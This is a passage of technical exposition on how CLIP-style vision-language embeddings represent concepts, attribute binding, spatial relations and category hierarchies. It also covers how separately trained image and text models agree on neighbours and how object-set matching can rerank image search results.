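Matched dictionaries offer another way to edit the query without shared directions, because text is used only to find the concept and the edit itself uses an image direction. To search for elephants, Lee and colleagues found the text direction that captions mentioning elephants activated most, relative to other captions. They then added its partner from the image dictionary to photographs without elephants. Across COCO's 80 object categories, this method ranked pictures of the requested object higher than the shared dictionaries did.

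Searching for several concepts by adding their directions can also count some of the same evidence twice. If the directions for "red" and "apple" have a cosine similarity of 0.3, an embedding that consists only of "apple" still scores 0.3 for "red". Part of this overlap arises because apples in photographs are often red, so a direction calculated as the average of red things minus the average of other things also contains some "apple".

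Zhou and Gerych tried to remove the overlap. A vision-language model labelled every training image for 256 concepts, and a regression on all the labels together estimated what each concept adds when the others stay fixed. They then trained small networks on top of a frozen SigLIP 2 model to push these directions towards right angles, while keeping images close to their captions. A search for a set of concepts $S$ ranks each image by

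$$\sum_{k\in S}\frac{x\cdot d_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k},$$

where $x$ is the image's new embedding and $d_k$ is the direction of concept $k$. Subtracting the average projection $\mu_k$ and dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma_k$ puts the concepts on the same scale.

The test used ten attributes of an image to search for it among 278 images, all from object classes that were absent from training. With directions calculated from simple averages, the right image was in the top five 57.2% of the time. The regression without the extra training scored 57.5%, so correcting for concepts that occur together made little difference on its own. Training that pushed the directions apart raised the score to 72.8% and changed ordinary search between images and captions by no more than 0.1 points. A version trained directly on searches for combinations of concepts scored 82.2%, although its directions overlapped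 almost twice as much. Separating concepts therefore helps when a search adds them together, but it isn't the only way to improve those searches.

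## What a single vector keeps of colours, relations and categories

A query made by adding the directions for "red", "cube", "blue" and "sphere" fits a red cube beside a blue sphere and a blue cube beside a red sphere equally well. To tell the two scenes apart, an embedding has to record which colour belongs to which object, a link researchers call binding.

A search engine can confuse these scenes even if its embeddings contain the binding, because the cosine similarity between an image and a text may not use it. In that case, a better way of comparing the embeddings is enough to fix the search. If the binding is missing from the embeddings, no comparison can restore it, and the encoders have to change.

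### Captions as unordered words

In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested CLIP and three other vision-language models on more than 50,000 cases. Many of these cases paired a photograph with two captions made of the same words, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP chose the right caption 59% of the time when the captions differed in a relation and 62% when they differed in which object had which attribute. Guessing would give 50%. For "to the left of" and "to the right of", CLIP scored 49%.

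Ordinary retrieval tests had hidden this weakness. Shuffling all the words in every COCO caption lowered CLIP's Recall@1 for finding an image's caption from 50.3% to 34.1%. The researchers describe such losses as marginal, which understates a drop of nearly a third, but a search that still works this well on scrambled sentences can't depend much on grammar.

CLIP can do well on the contrastive loss without learning much about word order. A training batch rarely contains two captions with the same words in different arrangements, so the words alone nearly always identify the right match. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore fine-tuned CLIP on batches that included rearranged captions and very similar images. The resulting model, NegCLIP, scored 80% on relations and 71% on attributes. However, the 80% is an average that weights every relation equally, and NegCLIP still scored 50% on left and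 right, which make up almost two thirds of the relation cases.

### Binding that cosine similarity misses

These tests all compare an image with a text, so they can't show whether the fault lies in the embeddings or in the comparison. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) examined each encoder separately in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*. They took computer-generated scenes of two coloured shapes from the CLEVR dataset and trained a linear probe for each shape to predict its colour from the embedding. The test scenes combined colours and shapes in ways the probes hadn't seen in training.

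The probes were right 96% of the time for images and 100% for captions. Knowing the two colours in a scene is enough to guess right about half the time, so the 12% expected from random guessing among the eight colours is too low a baseline. The researchers therefore also trained encoders to detect only which colours were present, not which objects had them. Probes on those embeddings reached 66% for images and 85% for text, so CLIP's embeddings do contain additional information about which colour belongs to which object. Yet CLIP chose the correct caption over one with the colours swapped only 58% of the time.

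A small example shows how both results can be true. Suppose the first coordinate stands for the four words that both scenes share, images record the binding in the second coordinate, and texts record it in the third:

| | Red cube, blue sphere | Blue cube, red sphere |
|---|---|---|
| Image | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0.8, −0.6, 0) |
| Caption | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | (0.8, 0, −0.6) |

A probe can recover the binding perfectly from either the image vectors or the text vectors, but every image has a cosine similarity of 0.64 with both the right caption and the wrong one. If a linear map moves the third text coordinate into the second, the similarity becomes 1 for the right caption and 0.28 for the wrong one.

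Koishigarina and colleagues kept CLIP's weights fixed and trained such a map, a matrix $A$ that changes the score from $x\cdot t$ to $x\cdot At$, using captions with swapped colours as wrong answers. Accuracy rose from 58% to 95%, and the cosine similarity between the image probes and the text probes rose from 0.20 to 0.75. This is strong evidence that the original score was not using information already present in CLIP's embeddings. The map is also convenient for search engines because it changes only the query, so stored image embeddings can stay as they are.

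The improvement was smaller for natural photographs. A map trained on COCO raised accuracy from 63% to 69% on the attribute test by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, and from 63% to 82% on their relation test, but it made single-object classification slightly worse.

Cosine similarity can also miss binding within a caption. *TIE* (2026) reports that the similarity between CLIP's final token vectors does not reliably indicate which adjective belongs to which noun, while attention in the encoder's first layer is informative. Image generators that encode prompts with CLIP also mix up attributes.

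### Why the two encoders disagree

A follow-up from May 2026, *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh), examined how CLIP stores objects. It estimated a vector for each object by averaging the embeddings of all scenes that contained it. The sum of two object vectors accounted for about 90% of the variance in caption embeddings and 75–78% in image embeddings. Subtracting one object's vector from a scene's embedding and adding another's also edited the scene. On CLEVR scenes, probes identified 98% of the edited embeddings as the intended new scene.

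This sum preserves binding only if the vector for "red cube" is more than "red" plus "cube". Otherwise, swapping the two objects' colours would leave the total unchanged. Uselis and colleagues found that this extra part follows no simple rule in CLIP. A small neural network couldn't predict object vectors from their concepts, which suggests that CLIP learns many combinations individually. If so, the image and text encoders share no rule that would produce matching vectors for a combination absent from their training data.

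That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect because the researchers didn't change the rule inside CLIP and measure the effect. They did show that using one vector per input doesn't necessarily cause the weakness. Small dual encoders trained from scratch on synthetic scenes learned to match new combinations when the training data covered enough others. In these models, concepts interacted by multiplication, which, unlike addition, can distinguish "red cube and blue sphere" from "blue cube and red sphere".

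### Binding that the image vector loses

Images with two objects are an easy case. When Koishigarina and colleagues added more objects, the accuracy of their image probes fell from about 90% to about 60%, while that of their text probes stayed above 80%. They suggest this is because objects in a picture can overlap, whereas a caption names them in separate words.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured this kind of loss in bits. Let $O$ be the list of which possible objects are present in a scene, and $Z$ the vector or set of vectors under study. The binding information in $Z$ is

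$$I(O;Z)=H(O)-H(O\mid Z),$$

where $H(O)$ is the uncertainty about the objects before seeing $Z$, and $H(O\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the two arrangements of the red and blue shapes are equally likely, $H(O)$ is 1 bit. A vector that records only the colours and shapes leaves that whole bit unresolved, so it contains no binding information.

The researchers applied this measure to several vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and compute a vector for each. Many of them, including some versions of CLIP, also have a summary token, a single vector that represents the whole image. In scenes with several objects, the summary token contained less than half of the binding information, while the full set of patch vectors contained almost all of it.

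Huang and colleagues estimated the remaining uncertainty from the errors of trained probes, so a better probe might find more information in the summary token. But they tried linear, quadratic and deeper probes, so much of the binding is probably missing. A better comparison between one image vector and one text vector can't recover the missing information, but a search engine that keeps several vectors per image could match the objects one by one.

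### Spatial relations in caption vectors

Captions lose information as well, especially about where things are. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, measured this in October 2026 by changing one word or phrase at a time. They took a caption such as "A cup is on a table" and replaced "on" with "beneath", or changed the colour of an object. They trained a linear probe to name the relation or colour from the original captions' vectors, then tested it on edited captions from other images. Their score, Evaluation-Invariant Concept Stability (EICS), is

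$$\text{EICS}=\Pr(\text{the probe names the new label})-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|},$$

where $|\mathcal{C}|$ is the number of possible labels. The second term subtracts the accuracy of random guessing.

They ran the same test on plain word counts, which contain the edited word but nothing about its context. The score is accuracy minus chance, which is 6.25% with 16 relations. For single-sentence captions, the probe on word counts was always right, scoring 0.938, while the probe on CLIP's vectors was right 54.9% of the time, scoring 0.487. CLIP therefore kept 52% of the word-level signal for relations, compared with 98% for colour.

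| Captions | Colour, CLIP | Colour, word counts | Relations, CLIP | Relations, word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template sentence | 0.765 | 0.784 | 0.487 | 0.938 |
| Short human-written descriptions | 0.890 | 0.917 | 0.291 | 0.938 |
| Up to five template sentences | 0.312 | 0.332 | 0.070 | 0.372 |

The loss also appears with human-written descriptions, so the artificial wording of the templates isn't the cause. Longer captions make the loss much worse. With captions of up to five sentences, CLIP kept 94% of the word-level signal for colour but only 19% for relations.

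CLIP loses most of the information about the relation when it condenses the caption into one vector. In the five-sentence captions, the vector at the relation word still identified the relation almost perfectly, with a score of 0.930, which is unsurprising because the encoder receives the word at that position. The vector at the end of the caption, from which CLIP computes the text embedding, had lost most of that information. Averaging all the token vectors raised the score for single sentences from 0.487 to 0.702 but hardly helped for the longer captions.

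Garg and Shani also checked whether the end vector encodes relations in a way that a linear probe can't read. Using a small neural network instead raised the score for long captions only from 0.066 to 0.086 on the same test split. Much of the information seems to be absent, although the probes were trained on just 1,196 relation captions, and more training data might reveal some of it.

Word counts are a useful baseline for testing whether a vector preserves the relation word, but they can't distinguish "cat on mat" from "mat on cat". A probe on CLIP's vectors told such pairs apart 57.4% of the time, compared with 50% for word counts. So CLIP's text vector contains less information than a bag of words about which relation the caption names, but slightly more about which object is where. Even this small advantage may come from some arrangements being more plausible than others, since cups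 are on tables far more often than tables are on cups.

The loss also affects image scores. The photograph matched the original caption better than the edited one in 61.6% of cases when the edit changed a colour, but in only 34% when it changed a spatial relation. If the relation had no effect on CLIP's score, the second figure should be near 50%, so some relation words probably raise the score whatever the picture shows.

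A wider text encoder didn't improve the spatial score for long captions, which was 0.066 in a CLIP model with 512-dimensional token vectors, and 0.053 and 0.045 in two models with 768-dimensional ones. All three text encoders had 12 layers, so the comparison doesn't test whether a deeper one would.

Larger text encoders can make a model worse overall. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026) trained 30 combinations of image and text encoders on about 12 million image-text pairs. With a standard image encoder, the average score on classification and retrieval fell from 38.1% with a text encoder of 18 million parameters to 37.7% with one of 63 million. They attribute the decline to overfitting, and stronger regularisation of the text encoder removed it. Their tests didn't isolate spatial relations, and the problem may be smaller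 with the much larger datasets that companies use.

### Categories within categories

CLIP preserves categories much better than relations. People arrange categories in levels, so that a poodle is a dog and a dog is an animal. In November 2026, Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, tested whether the embeddings have a matching arrangement, which they call hierarchical angular separation. It requires each category to be more similar to everything below it than to anything on another branch. For "dog", this means

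$$\cos(h_{\text{dog}},h_{\text{poodle}})>\cos(h_{\text{dog}},h_{\text{cat}}),$$

where $h$ is a category's embedding, such as the average embedding of its photographs. The same must hold for every breed of dog and every category outside the dog branch. Categories above "dog", such as "animal", don't count as outside.

The researchers measure failures by the violation rate, which is the share of non-dog categories at least as similar to "dog" as the least similar breed is. If the similarities are 0.8 for poodles and 0.7 for labradors, the threshold is 0.7. Suppose the other categories are wolf at 0.72, cat at 0.6, sparrow at 0.5 and car at 0.2. Only wolf reaches the threshold, so the violation rate is 25%. In practice, the researchers use a percentile instead of the minimum to limit the effect of outliers.

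They calculated the average rate for ImageNet photographs with categories from WordNet, a database that organises nouns by meaning. For comparison, they also shuffled the hierarchy:

| Image representation | Violations | Violations with shuffled hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 26.5% | 51.0% |
| Untrained image encoder | 27.9% | 56.8% |
| Trained CLIP | 3.0% | 32.9% |
| Random vectors | 76.0% | 76.3% |

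Photographs therefore have some of this structure before any learning, and training makes it much cleaner. Text embeddings had far more violations than image embeddings before training, but few afterwards. This makes sense because the spelling of "poodle" doesn't resemble that of "dog".

Nguyen and colleagues explain how contrastive training could pass the structure from images to text. People caption a photograph of a poodle as "poodle", "dog" or "animal". The loss pulls the text embedding for "dog" towards all the images with that caption, which include poodles, labradors and other breeds, so it ends up near their average. In a simplified model with fixed image embeddings, and leaving out random variation, the best text vector for concept $k$ is proportional to

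$$\mu_k-\xi_k\,\mu_{\text{all}}.$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the average image embedding for the concept, $\mu_{\text{all}}$ is the average over all images, and $\xi_k$ is a positive number that depends on how often the concept appears in captions. If the subtracted term and the random variation have a small enough effect, text embeddings preserve every clear ordering among the images, and only near-ties can reverse. The subtraction also moves text away from the average image, which would contribute to the modality gap.

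The captions matter as much as the images. In simulations, the researchers shuffled which images received the broader terms while keeping the number of captions for each concept the same, and violations in the text embeddings rose substantially. In their model, all concepts that no caption mentions get the same text embedding, however different their images look.

The proof penalises long vectors instead of requiring unit length as CLIP does, and for CLIP's actual loss the penalty has to be strong. Simulations with weaker penalties gave the same result, but the model doesn't cover the joint training of both encoders or explain why photographs have this structure. The violation rates also come from comparing images with images and texts with texts, so a low rate doesn't guarantee that a search for "dog" will rank every poodle above every cat.

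### Three dots and three fingers

In *Do vision models know that three is three?* (October 2026), Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh tested whether an abstract concept, such as the number three, has one direction across different kinds of image. Three dots look nothing like a handwritten 3, whereas dogs of different breeds look alike. They studied 46 vision encoders, including CLIP, using pictures of dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits and spheres.

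For each kind of picture, they paired images of two with the most similar images of three and subtracted one embedding from the other. The average difference gives a direction for the change from two to three. They then calculated the cosine similarity between this direction and the individual differences, both for the same kind of picture and for the others. For a CLIP model, the averages were:

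| Direction from | Dots | Fingers | Digits | Spheres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Fingers | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Digits | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| Spheres | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.72 |

All 46 encoders had a consistent direction within every kind of picture, but it carried over to another kind in only 46.9% of tests. All 12 transfers were better than chance in CLIP, while 8 of the 12 were indistinguishable from chance in a model trained on labelled images.

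CLIP's success here is modest, because a similarity can be statistically detectable but too small to be useful. The direction from fingers has a similarity of only 0.08 with the change from two dots to three, so the two are about 85 degrees apart. Adding it to the embedding of two dots would mostly move the query in an unrelated direction. SigLIP did better, with similarities between 0.17 and 0.54 across different kinds of picture.

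These results show that a concept's direction can differ between kinds of image, as well as between images and text, even when the embeddings contain the information. It varies less when the visual evidence stays similar. The change from dog to horse carried over in 99.3% of tests across photographs, sketches and other styles, and the change from young to old in 94.6% between faces and hands. The change from dry to wet carried over in only 18.3%, but Sonthalia and colleagues had just 30 images per group for that concept, so their test may have missed weak similarities.

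## Whether separately trained image and text models agree on neighbours

CLIP's two encoders learn from the same image–caption pairs, so we would expect their embeddings to resemble each other. A resemblance between a model trained only on images and a language model trained only on text would be more surprising. A cosine similarity between their vectors would be meaningless, because the vectors usually have different numbers of dimensions and nobody has fitted one set to the other. But the two models can still agree on which items are neighbours. For example, if the image model puts photographs of poodles near photographs of labradors, the language model may do the same with their captions.

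Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that neural networks trained on different data and modalities are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's idea that what we perceive is a shadow of an ideal reality. Their supporting argument concerns a contrastive model that learns which observations occur close together in time. At its best, the dot product of the embeddings of $a$ and $b$ equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

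$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

The pointwise mutual information of $a$ and $b$ is positive when they occur together more often than chance would predict. If every event had exactly one picture and one description, the probabilities would be the same for pictures and descriptions, and both models would learn the same dot products. Real captions are incomplete, and Huh and colleagues suggest that the amount of information pictures and captions share limits how far the models can agree.

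### Counting shared neighbours

To compare two models, Huh and colleagues give the images to one and the captions to the other. For each item $i$, they find the $k$ nearest other images, $N_k^{\text{img}}(i)$, and the $k$ nearest other captions, $N_k^{\text{txt}}(i)$. The mutual-nearest-neighbour score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\left|N_k^{\text{img}}(i)\cap N_k^{\text{txt}}(i)\right|}{k}.$$

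Suppose that each embedding is a single number, so the items lie on a line, and that $k=2$:

| Item | Image position | Caption position | Nearest two images | Nearest two captions | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labrador | 0 | 1 | Wolf, poodle | Poodle, wolf | 1 |
| Wolf | 1 | 3 | Labrador, poodle | Labrador, poodle | 1 |
| Poodle | 3 | 0 | Wolf, labrador | Labrador, wolf | 1 |
| Van | 7 | 8 | Bus, poodle | Bus, wolf | 0.5 |
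| Bus | 8 | 7 | Van, poodle | Van, wolf | 0.5 |

The score is 0.8. Two unrelated models would average $k/(n-1)$, which is 0.5 here. With $k=1$ the score falls to 0.6, because the nearest image to the labrador is the wolf, while the nearest caption is the poodle. Both models group the three animals together but arrange them differently. The score also ignores distances, so moving both vehicles ten units further from the animals in one model would not change it.

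Huh and colleagues compared the ten nearest neighbours ($k=10$) of each item in a set of 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, and took the highest score over all pairs of layers. Agreement was higher for language models that predicted text better and for better image models. The highest score was 0.16, compared with about 0.01 by chance, so even the best pair of models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten on average. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference.

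### Why larger models can look more alike

Other measures compare all the items at once. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) makes a table of the dot products between every two items in each model, after subtracting the average embedding, and calculates the cosine similarity of the two tables:

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\langle K,L\rangle}{\|K\|\,\|L\|}.$$

$\langle K,L\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries in the tables $K$ and $L$. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that such scores can rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common.

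The chance level of CKA depends on the vectors' width, the number of entries in each. Wider vectors have more ways to line up by chance, so this level grows with the ratio of width $d$ to the number of items $n$. For independent random vectors it is roughly $d/(n+d)$, or 0.5 when $d$ and $n$ are both 1,024. The chance level of the neighbour score is $k/(n-1)$, where $k$ is the number of neighbours compared per item, so it doesn't depend on width.

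The other reason is depth. A 24-layer image model and a 32-layer language model have 768 pairs of layers, and the best of 768 chance scores tends to be higher than the best of 100. This affects the neighbour score too. Larger models are usually wider and deeper, so these errors can produce the trend that the hypothesis predicts.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions. Each shuffle assigns captions to images at random and applies the same assignment to every layer. The researchers then repeat the whole search for the highest-scoring pair of layers. Several hundred shuffles show what the procedure yields without any real relationship, and the threshold $\tau$ is set so that only about 5% of these results exceed it. The calibrated score is

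$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A CKA of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.45 becomes 0.09, while a neighbour score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 becomes 0.14.

They repeated the original comparison with 204 pairs of image and language models, using a smaller set for Procrustes similarity, and calculated how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability:

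| Measure | What it compares | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | All dot products | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | All dot products, partly corrected for chance | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | Positions after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared neighbours, $k=10$ | Ten nearest items | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shared neighbours, $k=100$ | Hundred nearest items | 0.79 | 0.79 |

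All 204 pairs still scored above chance on the global measures that the researchers tested for significance, but there was much less evidence that global agreement grows as models improve. The neighbour scores kept their upward trend. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge on which items are neighbours.

They also tested whether the models agree on how close those neighbours are, using a version of CKA that gives weight only to very close items. After calibration, agreement was indistinguishable from chance for most model pairs. But the test is probably not very sensitive, because raw scores were close to 1 for every pair, which suggests that the measure reflected little besides each item's similarity to itself.

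### Links without distances

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested distances more directly. They objected that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once, because the neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. You, Jang and colleagues instead used a global measure without distances. For each model they computed the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and then counted the links that the two trees shared. In the five-item example, the trees share two of their four links, labrador to wolf and van to bus, so the overlap is 0.5.

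After calibration, this overlap was also above chance for all 204 model pairs and generally rose with model size. You et al. conclude that agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods. However, a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, so the new measure is partly a neighbour score. Across the model pairs, it had a rank correlation of 0.968 with the original neighbour score. Tree overlap is therefore weak evidence for a shared global layout.

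The result about distances is more convincing. You and colleagues put the link lengths from both models on a common scale, then gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between them. At a setting where a 10% difference in length cut a link's weight to about 0.39, the neighbour score fell to 39% of its original value and the tree overlap to 35%. Any such penalty lowers the scores, but they also rose less with model size as the penalty became stricter. Larger models therefore agree more on which items to link, but there is much less evidence that they agree more on the distances.

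### Larger collections and newer models

Ten neighbours among 1,024 items are only loosely "local", since they make up the nearest 1% of the collection. A poodle's neighbours might include most of the other animals. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the same queries but searched larger collections for their neighbours, comparing the image model DINOv2 with a three-billion-parameter language model, OpenLLaMA. With $k=10$, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million, where the models shared about one neighbour for every twelve queries. Pairs of models from the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so collection size alone doesn't explain the fall.

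When Koepke and colleagues let $k$ grow to 1% of the collection (150,000 neighbours in a collection of 15 million), the score between image and text stayed stable. They conclude that the models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. In a large collection, the nearest images to a photograph of a car may show other cars in the same pose, while the nearest captions name the same car model in any pose.

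Their tests on ImageNet complicate this conclusion. They compared how models rank all the distances between images, or between long captions of those images. Agreement between image and text models was only 51–58% of the agreement between image models. Within single categories, the figure was 77–85%, so the two kinds of model share some fine detail. Longer captions increased agreement only up to about 100–250 words.

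Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer followed the original trend on reasoning benchmarks. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (November 2026), Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues traced part of this to the captions. They compared 21 language models with the image model DINOv3. The correlation between general knowledge and neighbour agreement was 0.46 with noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 after a language model shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so accuracy seems to matter more than length. Scores on a mathematics benchmark did not correlate significantly with neighbour agreement. These tests used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so they support the trend only for broad neighbourhoods.

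### Predicting one model's vectors from the other's

In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, He, Trott and Khosla (2025) instead fitted a linear map to predict the language model's vector for a caption from the image model's vector for the picture, and another map for the reverse direction. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual values on examples left out of the fitting. Chance matches add little to a wide model's score because they don't carry over to new examples. Scores stayed around zero for mismatched images and captions.

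Predictions were best between the middle and late layers. Turning photographs grey or rotating them by 15 degrees made little difference, but removing everything except the background lowered the scores substantially. Among the changes to captions, scrambling the words caused the largest drop in scores for predicting text vectors from images. This suggests that the maps rely more on a scene's content than on its appearance.

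He and colleagues also used pairs of generated images in which people had chosen the better fit to a prompt. The preferred images gave higher scores. The researchers take this as evidence that the models share fine distinctions, but the scores are averages over whole groups of images, so they don't show that the maps could be used to pick the better image for a given prompt. Averaging the vectors of several captions for one picture also raised the scores, up to about ten captions, perhaps because it cancels differences in wording.

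### What shared neighbours allow a search engine to do

A search engine with a set of captioned photographs could use separately trained image and text models without fitting a map between them. It would use the text model to find the captions nearest to a typed query, then use the image model to find images similar to those captions' photographs in the rest of the collection. This depends on the two models agreeing on neighbours, and the extent of their agreement limits the results. The evidence supports using this method to find images of roughly the right kind, but not to pick one particular photograph out of millions. According to Koepke and colleagues, methods that match images to texts without any paired examples have worked only in restricted settings, such as datasets with 100 categories.

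High neighbour agreement between separately trained image and text models isn't enough for direct search. Herbst and colleagues found that DINO models paired with separately trained text embedding models scored above 0.3 on two datasets, higher than CLIP and SigLIP 2. But these pairs can't rank photographs for a typed query, as CLIP can, because their image and text vectors aren't comparable. The modality gap doesn't lower CLIP's neighbour score, because the score compares images only with images and captions only with captions. Reranking by local structure within CLIP's space doesn't depend on agreement between separate models.

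Shared neighbours also don't imply shared concept directions. Consider two models that place four vehicles on a plane:

| Item | Image model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Grey car | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Red car | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Grey van | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Red van | (3, 1) | (4, 0) |

Every item has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the score for $k=1$ is a perfect 1. In the image model, the step from grey to red is (0, 1) for both cars and vans, so adding it to the grey van gives the red van. In the language model, adding the same step to the grey van gives (3, 1), which is closer to the grey van than to the red one, so a search for a red van would return the grey van first.

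Even if both models had a consistent direction for red, we couldn't tell from the neighbour score whether the two directions matched, because rotating all of one model's vectors changes their directions but not their neighbours. A search engine would need a map between the models to translate the direction for red from one to the other. An accurate linear map would work, because it turns a fixed step in one space into a fixed step in the other. The maps that He and colleagues fitted are therefore more relevant to concept directions than any neighbour score, but the team didn't identify which features the maps preserve.

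In theory, separately trained image and text models could match in both distances and directions. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that models of two modalities learn the same representation up to a rotation if both modalities depict the same world and the training pairs relate the same states of that world. Ordinary language models learn to predict the next word instead, which may be why they match image models only partly. A text encoder with 109 million parameters, trained with the paper's method, agreed with image models better than language models 660 times its size did.

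## Reranking images by matching sets of objects

If one vector can't reliably record which colour belongs to which object, a search engine can give each object its own vector and compare the query and the image as two sets of vectors. This is slower than computing one cosine similarity, so CLIP first ranks the whole collection, and the engine then uses the set comparison to reorder only the top 50 or 100 images. Reranking can move the right image from 40th place to first, but it can't recover an image that CLIP left off this shortlist.

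*Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, April 2026) tests two ways of scoring sets of objects. On Urban1K, a set of 1,000 city photographs with long captions, Recall@1 rose from 42.8% to 78.4%. The gain is less impressive than it looks because the method uses written annotations of each image and does not have to detect the objects in the picture.

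### Three coloured shapes

The simplest of their tests uses six shapes in seven colours. Each image shows three coloured shapes at fixed positions on a white background. Repeats are allowed, which gives 13,244 combinations. The captions are lists such as "blue circle, green star, red pentagon". CLIP ranked the right image first for 3.5% of captions and in the top ten for 21.3%.

Prakash and colleagues then counted how often CLIP returned an image with the right colour but the wrong shape. CLIP most often confused pentagons with hexagons, and it also often confused stars with triangles and squares with hexagons. Distances between text embeddings correlated at only 0.51 with distances between the corresponding image embeddings. For triangles of different colours the correlation was 0.71, but for circles it was −0.21, so colours that were closer together in text tended to be slightly further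 apart in images. They conclude that retrieval fails because the two modalities arrange nearby items differently.

Another of their results counts against this explanation. They fitted a ridge regression, which is a linear map $A$ from text embeddings $t_i$ to image embeddings $x_i$ with a penalty on large entries:

$$\min_A\;\sum_i\|x_i-At_i\|^2+\lambda\|A\|^2.$$

Searching with the mapped query $At$ raised Recall@1 from 3.5% to 72.3% without any reranking. The map barely changed the mismatch between text distances and image distances, which fell from 0.00580 to 0.00578. If that mismatch were the main cause of the errors, most of them should have remained. The improvement fits better with the finding by Koishigarina and colleagues that both embeddings contain the binding but cosine similarity does not match it between them.

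The 72.3% figure also needs caution, because the paper doesn't state which image–caption pairs the map was fitted to. If they were the test pairs, the figure doesn't show how well the map works on new ones. Even if some combinations were held back for testing, the map would be specialised for 42 coloured shapes and might not help much with other pictures.

### Averaging the objects

CLEVR-HOPE contains computer-generated scenes in which every object has a shape, colour, material and size. A typical query is "a photo of a large red rubber sphere and a small blue metallic cube". In a collection of 1,000 such scenes, CLIP's Recall@10 was 23.0%.

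Prakash and colleagues first tried to improve this by encoding each object's phrase separately, steering the vectors towards the wanted attributes, and averaging them into one query. Recall@10 fell to 9.4% at best, a drop that reflects the steering as well as the separate encoding and averaging. Of 1,000 queries, 998 got worse on at least one attribute. When colour improved, shape got worse in 81% of cases.

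They also kept the steered vectors separate and scored each image by its worst-matching object. When they reranked a shortlist of 100 images this way, Recall@10 was only 8.9%, even though the shortlist contained the right image for 66.9% of queries. Comparing each object's phrase with an embedding of the whole image is therefore not enough, and the image must also be represented as separate objects.

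### One-to-one matching

Suppose the query has $M$ object vectors $q_j$ and a candidate image has $N$ object vectors $c_l$. The penalty $D_{jl}$ for pairing $q_j$ with $c_l$ is their cosine distance.

Take a query for a red cube and a blue sphere, and an image that contains an orange cube and a teal sphere. The costs might be:

| | Orange cube | Teal sphere |
|---|---|---|
| Red cube | 0.1 | 0.6 |
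| Blue sphere | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Pairing cube with cube and sphere with sphere gives a total of 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, while the other pairing gives 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. Hungarian matching chooses the pairing with the lower total and uses that total as the image's score, so images with lower scores rank higher. With 20 objects on each side, there are more than two billion billion possible pairings, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one in a number of steps that grows with the third power of the number of objects.

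Matching phrases preserves binding because each phrase keeps an object's attributes together. For the query "red cube, blue sphere", an image of a blue cube and a red sphere matches all four words but neither phrase exactly.

### Fused Gromov–Wasserstein

The second method, Fused Gromov–Wasserstein (FGW), uses optimal transport, which can split an object's weight between several partners. Each query object has a weight of $1/M$, and each candidate object has room for $1/N$. A transport plan $T$ is a table in which $T_{jl}$ is the weight that goes from query object $j$ to candidate object $l$. The plan must assign all the query objects' weight and fill every candidate object.

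The first part of the score is the ordinary transport cost, which multiplies each weight by the cost of the pair:

$$\langle D,T\rangle=\sum_{j,l}D_{jl}\,T_{jl}.$$

The second part, the Gromov–Wasserstein term, never compares a query object directly with a candidate object. It compares distances within the query, $D^Q$, with distances within the candidate, $D^C$:

$$\text{GW}(T)=\sum_{j,j',l,l'}\big(D^Q_{jj'}-D^C_{ll'}\big)^2\,T_{jl}\,T_{j'l'}.$$

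If two query objects are far apart but their partners are close together, this term is large. FGW combines the two parts and looks for the plan with the lowest total:

$$\min_T\;\big[(1-\beta)\,\langle D,T\rangle+\beta\,\text{GW}(T)\big].$$

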